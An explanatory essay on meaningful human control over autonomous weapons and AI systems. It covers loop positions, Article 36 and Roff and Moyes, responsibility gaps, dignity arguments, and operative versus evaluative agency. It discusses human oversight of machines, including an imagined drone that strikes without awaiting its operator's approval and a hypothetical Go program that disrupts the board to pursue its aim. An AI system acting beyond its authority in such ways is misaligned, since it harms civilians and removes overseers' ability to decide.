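# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and the distinction between operative and evaluative agency

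## What is meaningful human control, and where did the demand for it come from?

Meaningful human control means controlling an autonomous system well enough to be properly answerable for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners introduced it in 2013. Philosophers, engineers and regulators have since applied it to self-driving cars, medicine and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Most people who use the phrase agree that some human control is necessary but disagree about what makes it good enough.

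Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes an imagined case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that shows why a human's presence does not ensure meaningful control. An MQ-9 Reaper drone with AI software detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts its operators and requests permission to strike before the vehicle gets there. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding whether to approve the strike. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

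The operator was at the post, had received the alert and had the formal power to approve or reject the strike, but the software did not wait for an answer. Suppose the operator had pressed "approve" after ten seconds, trusting the drone's classification, with no time to check who was in the vehicle. A human would then have authorised the strike, but it is doubtful that this would have been meaningful control. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the operator, since developers built the software and a campaign planner had cleared it to strike in remote areas.

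### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A U.S. Department of Defense directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), uses nearly the same words. States have not agreed on an international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update its directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

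The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the operator's role, which the Congressional Research Service contrasts with a definition based on technological sophistication. Quite simple weapons can therefore qualify. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), Noah Tan gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s. He puts it in the same class as the Russian V2U of 2025, which reportedly uses AI to pick its targets.

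Writers on the subject usually describe the operator's part by a position relative to a "loop" of decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), distinguished three:

- Human in the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it.
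- Human out of the loop: the weapon does both without any human input after activation.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013) pointed out that the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers both weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of the loop.

Weapons do not always fit clearly into one of these positions. An operator may have the power to override a weapon but no real opportunity to use it, and for that reason Human Rights Watch counted weapons under very limited supervision as fully autonomous. Its report cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, as saying that oversight by a "rubber stamp" would not be effective. A weapon's position also depends as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop,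 but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. Trabucco's drone is harder to classify because it requested permission, as a weapon with a human in the loop would, but then treated the absence of a refusal as enough to proceed.

The terms are also an unreliable guide to what a military has promised. Officials often cite an American rule that a human must be in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions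 with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Control and oversight

Monitoring a system differs from directing it, though laws and policies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) take a definition of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In the same literature, oversight means monitoring what others do without doing it oneself, and the overseer may or may not step in afterwards.

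Manheim and Homewood then distinguish control, which works before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which works after the event or at the level of policy. Through oversight, people detect failures, repair the damage and give others a reason to avoid future failures. Some oversight also aims at prevention, but it depends on control to do so. For example, an alarm that alerts a supervisor to a machine's odd behavior prevents nothing unless the supervisor can stop the machine.

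Whether a person is overseeing a system or controlling it depends on where one draws the system's boundaries. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the production line, or as the controlling part of a larger system that includes both the inspector and the line. Whichever label managers choose, Manheim and Homewood conclude, they should state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

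Weapons make the difference between oversight and control easy to see. Someone who watches a missile's camera feed but cannot call off the missile has oversight without control. A commander who sets a missile's search area before launch has some control, even if she sees nothing afterward. The operator in Trabucco's case had a screen, a few seconds, and a button, but the software could operate without anyone pressing it.

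### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. It shares its name with the article of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. On 23 April 2013, it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and published a paper on British policy, which it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

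Article 36's paper *Killer Robots* (2013) challenged a government promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had said that this could be "entirely legal". The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little. As Article 36 observed, a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. If that were enough to count as human control, the promise would not rule out any weapon.

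Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

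The words "individual attacks" are important because they match how international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, treats attacks. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge it in its circumstances, for instance whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Article 36 (2014) therefore tied meaningful control to the individual attack. One attack may strike several objects, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it carries out several attacks that each require their own timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

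This demand does not require a person to fire every shot. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, discusses sensor-fused weapons, which militaries already had. A commander fires such a weapon over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first match, which may be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander cannot intervene after launch, so her control lies in the choice of pattern, area and time. She can know what else is in the area if it is small and fixed and the search is short, but not if the weapon searches widely for hours.

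In her Modern War Institute article, Trabucco objects to all three requirements. She argues that the first adds nothing because commanders already have a legal duty to inform themselves. The second, a positive human action before each engagement, would lose the speed for which militaries want autonomy. The third, accountability, in her view comes after the event and so doesn't affect how the system behaves. Her second objection is too broad, because a commander who launches a sensor-fused weapon has taken a positive action to start the attack, even though the sensors choose the object. But it holds if each engagement counts as a separate attack, since requiring a human action for each one would slow the system.

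### What Roff and Moyes added

Heather Roff, a researcher then at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave a fuller account in April 2016, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense. From there they list four elements:

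- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

This account adds two concerns to those of the 2013 paper: the machine itself, and the chance to intervene once it is running. Predictability in their sense depends partly on the device and partly on where it operates. In a companion paper (Article 36, 2016), Moyes concluded from this that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control. The comparison assumes equal complexity because a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

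Roff and Moyes also include the periods before and after attacks in their account of control. Designers, buyers and trainers shape control before a war, commanders exercise it during attacks, and courts and military authorities enforce accountability afterwards. This gives them an answer to Trabucco's third objection, because people act differently when they expect to face consequences. But Roff and Moyes still require control during attacks at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A general's order for a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

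Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to keep the legal concept of an "attack" limited to local events, because the law does not fix its boundaries. Otherwise, a state whose weapon can strike scattered objects of one type over several days might call the whole operation a single attack, make one legal judgement at the start, and claim to have complied with every rule. They concede that how close together the targets must be and how long one attack may last are partly open questions, and that any threshold will be a political choice. Their account can therefore rank one use of a weapon as more controlled than another, but it does not establish where control stops being meaningful.

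### Why "meaningful"

Critics complained early that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes agreed but denied that this was a fault. In the companion paper, Article 36 says the word indicates that the necessary form of control still needs to be defined, and argues that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it is broad and general, derives from a principle rather than an outcome, and suggests human meaning instead of something administrative or technical.

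The choice of word matters more than he allows. "Appropriate", the word in the American directive, can be read to mean that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and Just Security reports that the United States defended its phrase on that ground in 2016. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that commanders must meet in every situation.

The phrase spread partly because it was open enough for people who disagreed about a ban, or about what future machines would be able to do, to use it. By November 2013 Human Rights Watch (2013) was calling for meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions", whereas Article 36 had called for it over individual attacks. In April 2014 Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, urged that humans keep "meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack", in a speech that Article 36 quoted.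 Diplomats took up the phrase in talks at the United Nations in Geneva, where it let them begin with what humans contribute to existing weapons and put off defining machine autonomy.

The same openness makes the phrase easy to endorse. When some states called the concept vague in 2015, Article 36 (2015) replied that those states had themselves promised to keep weapons under human control and should be able to explain how they would do it. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the states' promises were also vague.

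### Two ideas behind the demand

The debate draws on the older idea that responsibility requires knowledge and control. A person is fairly answerable for an outcome only if she was able to affect it and knew, or should have known, enough about what she was doing. When nobody meets both conditions, there may be no one who can fairly answer for a harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The other idea is that the capacity to carry out a task (here called operative agency) differs from the capacity to judge whether anyone should carry it out (evaluative agency). Moyes, in the Article 36 paper, gives the example of a weapon programmed to strike heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles. The weapon implements a process, while the commander applies the law by judging that this attack is lawful at this place and time. He adds that the argument does not depend on how capable the machine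 becomes.

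## What is human control supposed to protect?

People who demand human control over autonomous weapons usually give one of three reasons. They want to prevent unlawful or mistaken harm, to keep someone answerable for the harm that does occur, or to respect the dignity of the people the weapons kill. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini match each reason to a role for the human controller. As a "fail-safe actor", she stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", she has enough control for a court to hold her criminally responsible if an attack is unlawful. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that decisions about people's lives rest with someone who can understand and act on moral reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini count control as meaningful only if the human fulfils all three roles.

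One objection threatens all three reasons. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, pointed to human soldiers' poor record of following the laws of war and suggested that machines might do better. A machine feels no fear, anger or frustration. Its designers could program it to hold fire when in doubt, and it might aim more precisely. Arkin did not claim that such machines existed, and he expected "daunting problems" in building them, such as getting them to distinguish targets from everything else. But his suggestion leads to what we can call the outcome objection: if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer innocent people than soldiers do, it seems wrong to insist on human control.

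### Preventing unlawful or mistaken harm

Besides forbidding excessive harm to civilians, the laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions. From these duties one can argue for human control as follows:

1. Attackers must take all feasible precautions against harming civilians unlawfully.
2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes make mistakes that a trained person would notice and could stop.
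3. It is feasible to put a person in a position to stop those mistakes.
4. Therefore, attackers must put a person in that position.

Some evidence that machines make such mistakes comes from adversarial testing, in which researchers search for inputs that fool a system. In these tests, image classifiers have labeled school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. People rarely confuse such things, though they make other mistakes when they are tired or frightened. The examples date from the 2010s, and newer systems may classify the same images correctly, but the argument depends only on people and machines tending to fail in different cases. If they do, a weapon with a lower overall error rate than soldiers may still kill civilians whom a soldier would have spared.

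This argument is about outcomes, so the outcome objection could defeat it. If a human supervisor made a weapon more dangerous to civilians, the duty to take precautions would count against having a supervisor. Arkin's comparison of machines with soldiers does not show that a supervisor has this effect, because the relevant comparison is between a weapon that works alone and the same weapon with a competent supervisor. A supervisor who can only cancel attacks will usually reduce the number of civilians an attacking weapon kills, since she can stop its mistakes but cannot add attacks of her own. With a system that shoots down incoming rockets, though, a mistaken cancellation could let a rocket fall on a town. The case for a fail-safe actor therefore depends on the weapon, and engineers could in principle settle it by testing.

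The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus doubts that the objection applies to real weapons. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), he wrote that autonomous weapons were unlikely to be more reliable than soldiers with the technology then available, and that he could hardly see how a machine would ever judge whether a person was a legitimate target. The first claim could go out of date, but he also gave reasons that depend less on the state of the technology. A fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than one soldier, so a rare error may be very large. A military that releases a weapon without a communication link may also be unable to take back control of it. His example is an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas when the war ends. He compares such weapons to landmines, except that they could remain much more ready for combat.

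He thinks it is usually reckless to release an unpredictable weapon where it might meet civilians, even if it is designed to attack only vehicles or ships. A robotic tank, for example, could run over a pedestrian on the way to its target. He allows that the same weapon might be acceptable in an extremely remote place. If he is right, preventing harm requires people to decide where the weapon may go and to be able to recall it or switch it off, as well as to approve its attacks.

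### Keeping someone answerable

The second reason for human control rests on the argument from responsibility gaps. Andreas Matthias made the argument about learning machines in general in 2004, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow made it about weapons in 2007. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, illustrates it with an imagined case. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have indicated that they want to surrender, because it has wrongly classified them as legitimate targets. If a human controller had chosen to bomb the column, that person would probably be responsible. In this case, the argument runs:

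1. A war can be just only if someone is responsible for the wrongful killings in it.
2. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it.
3. Neither the commander nor the drone's makers had control over the bombing of this column, because the drone selected it.
4. The drone cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

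Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that the machine makes its own decision, which comes between the commander's order and the deaths. Unpredictability alone would not relieve the commander of responsibility. As Himmelreich points out, Sparrow accepted that a commander who fires long-range artillery remains responsible even though she cannot predict exactly what the shells will hit.

Himmelreich rejects the premise that the commander lacked control. He gives a definition on which a person has control over an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

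- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time has this control over the bombing. The commander of the patrolling drone lacks this control over the bombing of the column, since in similar situations the drone would have attacked something else, or nothing. But she controls a broader outcome, that the drone goes on patrol and may or may not bomb something. Without her order, nobody in the region would face that risk. Himmelreich calls the bombing of this column a particular outcome and the broader one a probabilistic outcome.

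Himmelreich uses two further cases to argue that control over the risk is enough for responsibility. In the first, a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. He has no control over which captive dies, yet he is clearly responsible. A drone's commander may not have the killer's bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue. The head of a rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. She wanted no one to die and may have done nothing blameworthy, but people can still ask her to justify the decision. The drone's commander is in the same position. She must answer for the risk she took, and she is also to blame if she took it negligently or recklessly. Himmelreich thinks she can hardly plead ignorance, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes, and armies test new weapons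 and tell commanders how often they fail.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it makes the commander responsible for sending the drone, and not directly for the deaths of the soldiers who tried to surrender. Himmelreich accepts this consequence. His definition also gives the same result for a commander who releases a drone over an empty desert and one who releases it over a city, since each controls whether anyone faces the risk. The definition helps identify who is responsible, but judging whether she controlled the weapon well enough requires a further standard, such as recklessness.

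Amoroso and Tamburrini think that long patrols make even this kind of control harder to maintain. To rely on Himmelreich's definition, a commander must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one she imagined when she gave the order. A newer model of the Harpy drone can search for radar for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may move a radar unit next to a school. Himmelreich could reply that this too is part of the foreseeable risk. But a criminal court usually needs proof of intent or knowledge, and a general awareness that weapons sometimes fail may not be enough. A commander could therefore be morally answerable for a killing without being guilty of a war crime.

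States can fill part of that gap by paying compensation. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant charged with murdering seventeen civilians in a shooting rampage in Afghanistan. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation repairs a loss but doesn't condemn the wrong or punish the individual who did it, as a criminal trial does. Both points seem correct, and they suggest that "keeping someone answerable" covers several aims. Victims may want money, an explanation, an apology or a conviction, and of these a conviction requires the most control by an individual.

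### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks (2024) think that the search for someone to blame distracts from the real problem. In *Artificial agents*, they define a responsibility gap narrowly, as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine did, but no human is available to take it. They argue that such a case is impossible. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

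Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why responsibility gaps seem to exist. Sometimes people assume that a terrible event must be somebody's fault when it was an accident. In other cases they look only at those who were close to the event. Suppose a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent. Nobody was driving, but the engineers are indirectly to blame, much as a driver who was too drunk to avoid a crash is to blame for having got into the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticise the habit of asking whether a human who had done the same thing would be responsible, which they find in Himmelreich's definition of a gap. They think a young child is a better comparison, because young children are not yet full moral agents either, and nobody thinks blame is missing when one of them causes harm.

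Their argument refutes a claim about blame after the event, but it doesn't affect the related demand that armies arrange in advance for a particular person to be answerable for what a weapon does. An army can fail to meet this demand, and it is coherent to criticise it for that failure. Amoroso and Tamburrini's accountability attractor is best understood as a demand of this kind.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose speaking of control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without that ability can emulate it by behaving as if it responded to such reasons. They measure the shortfall by the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, whether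 or not he hits anyone. A sober, careful driver who is blinded by the sun may kill someone without having had a control gap, because the risk she posed was acceptable. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some weaknesses as part of being human.

The people who build, maintain and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. Regulators might, for instance, keep drones away from built-up areas. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close such gaps: making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety, and controlling it socially. This approach falls between two earlier conclusions. Sparrow thought armies should not use weapons that create responsibility gaps, while Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines. If the problem is a control gap, people can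 look for ways to reduce the risk and refuse to use the machine only where nobody can reduce it enough.

The proposal also makes human control less central. The gap is in the machine's control over its own behaviour, and human control is only one way to make up for it. If better engineering would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, control gaps provide no further reason to involve a human. The outcome objection then applies as strongly here as it did to the argument from preventing harm.

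It has less force against the demand for answerability, though it still has some. Suppose soldiers guarding a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and an identifiable person would answer for each death. Autonomous weapons would kill four, and nobody would answer for those deaths. Choosing the soldiers would mean accepting six more deaths so that someone could be held responsible for all ten. That is hard to defend, because we hold people responsible partly to protect others from harm. A defender of accountability can reply that the weapons' death toll might rise, because an army that never has to answer for its weapons' mistakes has less reason to correct them.

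The example also makes the choice starker than it usually is. If Himmelreich is right, the officer who deploys the safer weapon can answer for deploying it, so the town can have fewer deaths and still have someone responsible. Answerability is therefore a good reason to require an identifiable person behind every deployment, but a weaker reason to require a human decision before every shot.

### Respecting the dignity of those harmed

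Arguments from dignity do not depend on weapons making mistakes. They apply even when a weapon kills only enemy soldiers whom it was lawful to kill. A common version runs:

1. Killing a person is compatible with respect for that person only if someone who can recognise the value of a human life decides on it.
2. A machine cannot recognise the value of a human life.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills a person, the machine alone decides on that person's death.
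4. Therefore, the killing fails to respect the person, even if it is accurate and lawful.

In 2012, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." On this view, a machine would not be doing justice even if it always reached the same verdict as a good judge.

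Leveringhaus denies that the machine alone decides. A human who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants makes the macro-choice that combatants in the area are to die. The machine makes only the micro-choice of which combatant to attack. He compares this to an artillery operator firing a shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers there, or none, and nobody may ever know why one man died and another lived. Few people think that this violates the dead man's dignity, and Leveringhaus concludes that the machine's micro-choice does not violate dignity either.

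A critic could answer that the artillery operator at least understands what it means to die and runs a similar risk himself. Leveringhaus replies that much of modern war already lacks this relationship between attacker and target. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, bombed coordinates they had received, and never saw the people below. So either all such killing violates dignity, which would support pacifism, or autonomous killing does not violate it in any distinctive way. He makes an exception for robots that kill cruelly, such as with a flamethrower, but the objection there is to the cruelty of the weapon rather than its autonomy.

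The comparison with artillery works only if everyone the weapon might attack is a combatant. Leveringhaus assumes this for the sake of argument, though he doubts that real machines could ensure it. A weapon that must classify a man with a shovel as a soldier or a farmer determines whether he belongs to the group that may be attacked, which an artillery shell never does. The premise that the machine decides is therefore more plausible for weapons that classify people than for those that choose targets within a group a human has identified.

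Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, scholars of international law, share some of Leveringhaus's doubts. They find it unclear what morally separates a soldier's decision from the decisions of those who programmed and deployed a weapon, and they look for the difference in the soldier's freedom to choose. They grant for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may keep the laws of war better than soldiers. But those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets without obliging them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was legally free to shoot but did not, partly because of the trousers, whereas a weapon programmed to attack every legitimate target would have fired.

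Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's ability to refuse to shoot for any reason, even on a whim. A soldier who can refuse remains a person with a life of his own and is more than an instrument of war, and his target can still hope to live. They connect this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people should be part authors of their own lives. They also argue that, across the battlefield, soldiers use only some of the force the law allows, whereas machines could constantly use all of it against every legitimate target.

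The outcome of an autonomous attack can be predetermined even if the weapon is unpredictable. As Leveringhaus puts it, nobody may know when, where or whom a weapon will kill, but once it has selected a human target it will carry out its programming. There is no possibility that it will reconsider the attack.

Leveringhaus defends human control for much the same reason, but without appealing to dignity. He thinks combatants have no moral claim against their enemies not to be killed, so an accurate autonomous weapon does not wrong them. Yet killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and pity or mercy sometimes leads soldiers to hold their fire. If nobody is present when the weapon strikes, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Even a pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button. This ability to reconsider whether to attack at all is an example of evaluative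 agency, and it is largely independent of how well the attacker can aim.

The outcome objection could defeat the dignity argument as Shany and Shereshevsky present it. They concede that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced harm and suffering, and that it would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held fire as people do. Many philosophers take a stricter view, holding that no gain in numbers can justify treating a person without respect. Leveringhaus also accepts that lives saved can outweigh the loss of human agency, provided that the gain is large. None of these three writers says how large it would have to be.

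Their concession is reasonable, because the freedom they value does not benefit everyone equally. An attacker who is free to depart from the usual practice of war may spare an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, but may also break the rules out of fear or vengeance and harm civilians, whom the law already protects. If machines killed many fewer civilians, insisting on human control for the sake of choice would preserve some soldiers' chance of mercy while allowing more civilians to die. If the reduction in harm were small or uncertain, the argument from choice would still have considerable weight.

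### Different purposes call for different controls

Whether a form of control is adequate depends on which of these things it is meant to protect. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for such control often don't state its purpose, and that they must do so before they can decide how institutions should provide it.

How people should control a border gun that can detect and shoot people by itself depends on the purpose of that control. If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, the gun needs a supervisor with a clear view and enough time to notice that an approaching figure is a child or has raised his hands. A fence that keeps civilians out might protect them just as well. If the purpose is to keep someone answerable, an officer must know how often the gun fails and decide to switch it on, but she doesn't need to watch it all night.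 If the purpose is to preserve the chance of mercy, neither the fence nor the officer's earlier decision is enough, because someone must consider each person the gun is about to shoot and be free to let that person go.

The requirements for human control are different if the machine shoots down rockets. No human is the target, so the argument from dignity barely applies, and a person who had to approve each interception might be too slow to save anyone. Somebody should still be accountable for putting the system into service. A self-driving car is also not meant to harm anyone, so the strongest reasons for human control over cars are safety and accountability, and most of what Shany and Shereshevsky say about sparing an enemy does not apply.

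The purposes can also conflict. An army that wants someone to be answerable might station an operator beside a weapon that acts too fast for her to stop. She would be easy to identify after a disaster, but it would be unfair to blame her for something she could not prevent, and her presence would not have made anyone safer. An army might also make a weapon safer by removing an operator who often cancels the wrong attacks, but then no one would be left who could show mercy.

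Amoroso and Tamburrini respond to such differences by varying the required degree of control according to the weapon, its targets and its surroundings, but they insist that all three human roles remain filled. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control, because most policy proposals for AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or judgement to reduce risk. For the border gun, such a taxonomy would have to distinguish the officer who switches it on from the supervisor who can stop it, since either could satisfy a policy that required only "a human in control".

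## What is the difference between operative and evaluative agency?

Operative agency is the capacity to choose and carry out steps towards a given aim. Evaluative agency is the capacity to judge, for reasons, whether an aim or action is right or worthwhile, and to revise it accordingly. A supervisor who approved every shot a border gun took, without asking whether the people on its screen ought to be shot, would be using only her operative agency. She would not be making the judgement that most people want a human there to make. The two terms are not standard, but many philosophers make a similar distinction under other names.

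Adults normally have both capacities, so the distinction does not settle which jobs should go to machines and which to people. Evaluative agency is also not the same as control, since a person may judge an attack to be wrong but be unable to stop it. Anyone who thinks humans must keep the evaluative decisions has to show either that machines lack evaluative agency or that something is wrong with relying on theirs, and the philosopher Scott Robbins has argued for both claims.

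### Finding a launcher and judging an attack

Suppose an army sends out a drone to find mobile rocket launchers of a particular type. The drone plans a search route, compares its camera images with stored ones, flies lower when clouds block its view, and keeps following a launcher that drives under trees. All of this is operative agency, even if the drone's designers cannot predict its route, because the army has fixed the aim and the drone only chooses steps towards it. Anyone with a clear photograph can check whether it found the right kind of vehicle.

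The drone finds a launcher parked beside a block of flats where about twenty people live. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so the commander has to ask how much this launcher matters today. If it is about to fire on a town, destroying it may save many lives. If it has run out of rockets and the front has moved on, the same strike would kill the same residents for almost no military advantage. The photograph could look identical in both cases. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so the commander cannot calculate the answer and has to weigh them herself. Even if she concludes that the strike would be lawful, she may decide to wait until the launcher drives away from the flats.

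An engineer could try to replace her judgement with a rule, such as "attack only if fewer than five civilians are within fifty metres". The drone might apply this rule perfectly, but someone chose the number five before anyone knew about this launcher. The rule would permit killing four people to destroy an empty launcher and forbid killing six to save a town. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also contrasts following rules with exercising judgement, and rejects the idea that technical compliance is enough for ethical conduct in war. Commanders follow rules too, but unlike the drone, they can notice when a rule no longer makes sense.

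Operative agency can be highly sophisticated. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its moves had an estimated one-in-10,000 chance of being played, and it turned out to be brilliant. But the program's aim of winning was fixed from the start. In his dissertation *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) imagines a Go program with a slightly different aim, to stop its opponent from winning. When this program has no chance of winning, it messes up the board. Doing so is an effective way to pursue its aim, so only someone who can evaluate that aim will see that something has gone wrong.

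### Similar distinctions

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, classifies agents by the functions they can perform, and leaves aside the question of what goes on in their minds. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes four kinds of agency that an agent might have within a limited domain such as traffic:

- Basic agency: pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, like a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
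- Principled agency: pursuing a goal within rules about what one may and may not do, as players do in a sport.
- Supervised and deferential agency: pursuing a goal within rules while an authority, such as a referee, watches and can step in.
- Responsible agency: pursuing a goal within rules while being able to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend or change that conduct on the basis of principles.

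A self-driving car has the first three kinds of agency. It finds its way to a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to a driver who can take over or to engineers who can change its software. Nyholm argues that it lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against its actions. He also regards military robots as supervised and deferential agents.

Principled agency does not require the ability to evaluate one's principles. Arkin's imagined weapon, which would hold fire when in doubt, would be a principled agent. It might have excellent rules and behave better than most soldiers, but it could not judge whether the rules suited a particular case. Responsible agency is much closer to evaluative agency, but Nyholm's definition has a social side that evaluative agency need not have. Responsible agents owe each other justifications and can defend their position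 when others object. A hermit who decides that his life's project is worthless, and drops it without telling anyone, has used his evaluative agency. The social side also matters for control over weapons, since a commander who cannot explain her decision can hardly answer for it.

Nyholm also asks who gives an agent its goals. A small child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting on its own. A child raking leaves because a parent told it to is working with the parent, even if it does most of the raking. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, and the child holds the gun, we consider the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are like the child with the rake or the gun, because people set their goals and supervise them. He concludes that responsibility gaps are much rarer than many philosophers fear, although he accepts that they could arise if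 humans completely lost control of a robot.

In Nyholm's example of a car, the passenger chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car gets there, so people determine the means as well as the end. Choosing means can also involve judging what is acceptable, as when deciding how much room the car should leave when it overtakes a cyclist. Proportionality, too, concerns whether a means is justified. Operative agency therefore lets an agent work out whether a step will achieve its aim, while evaluative agency lets it judge whether the step or the aim is justified.

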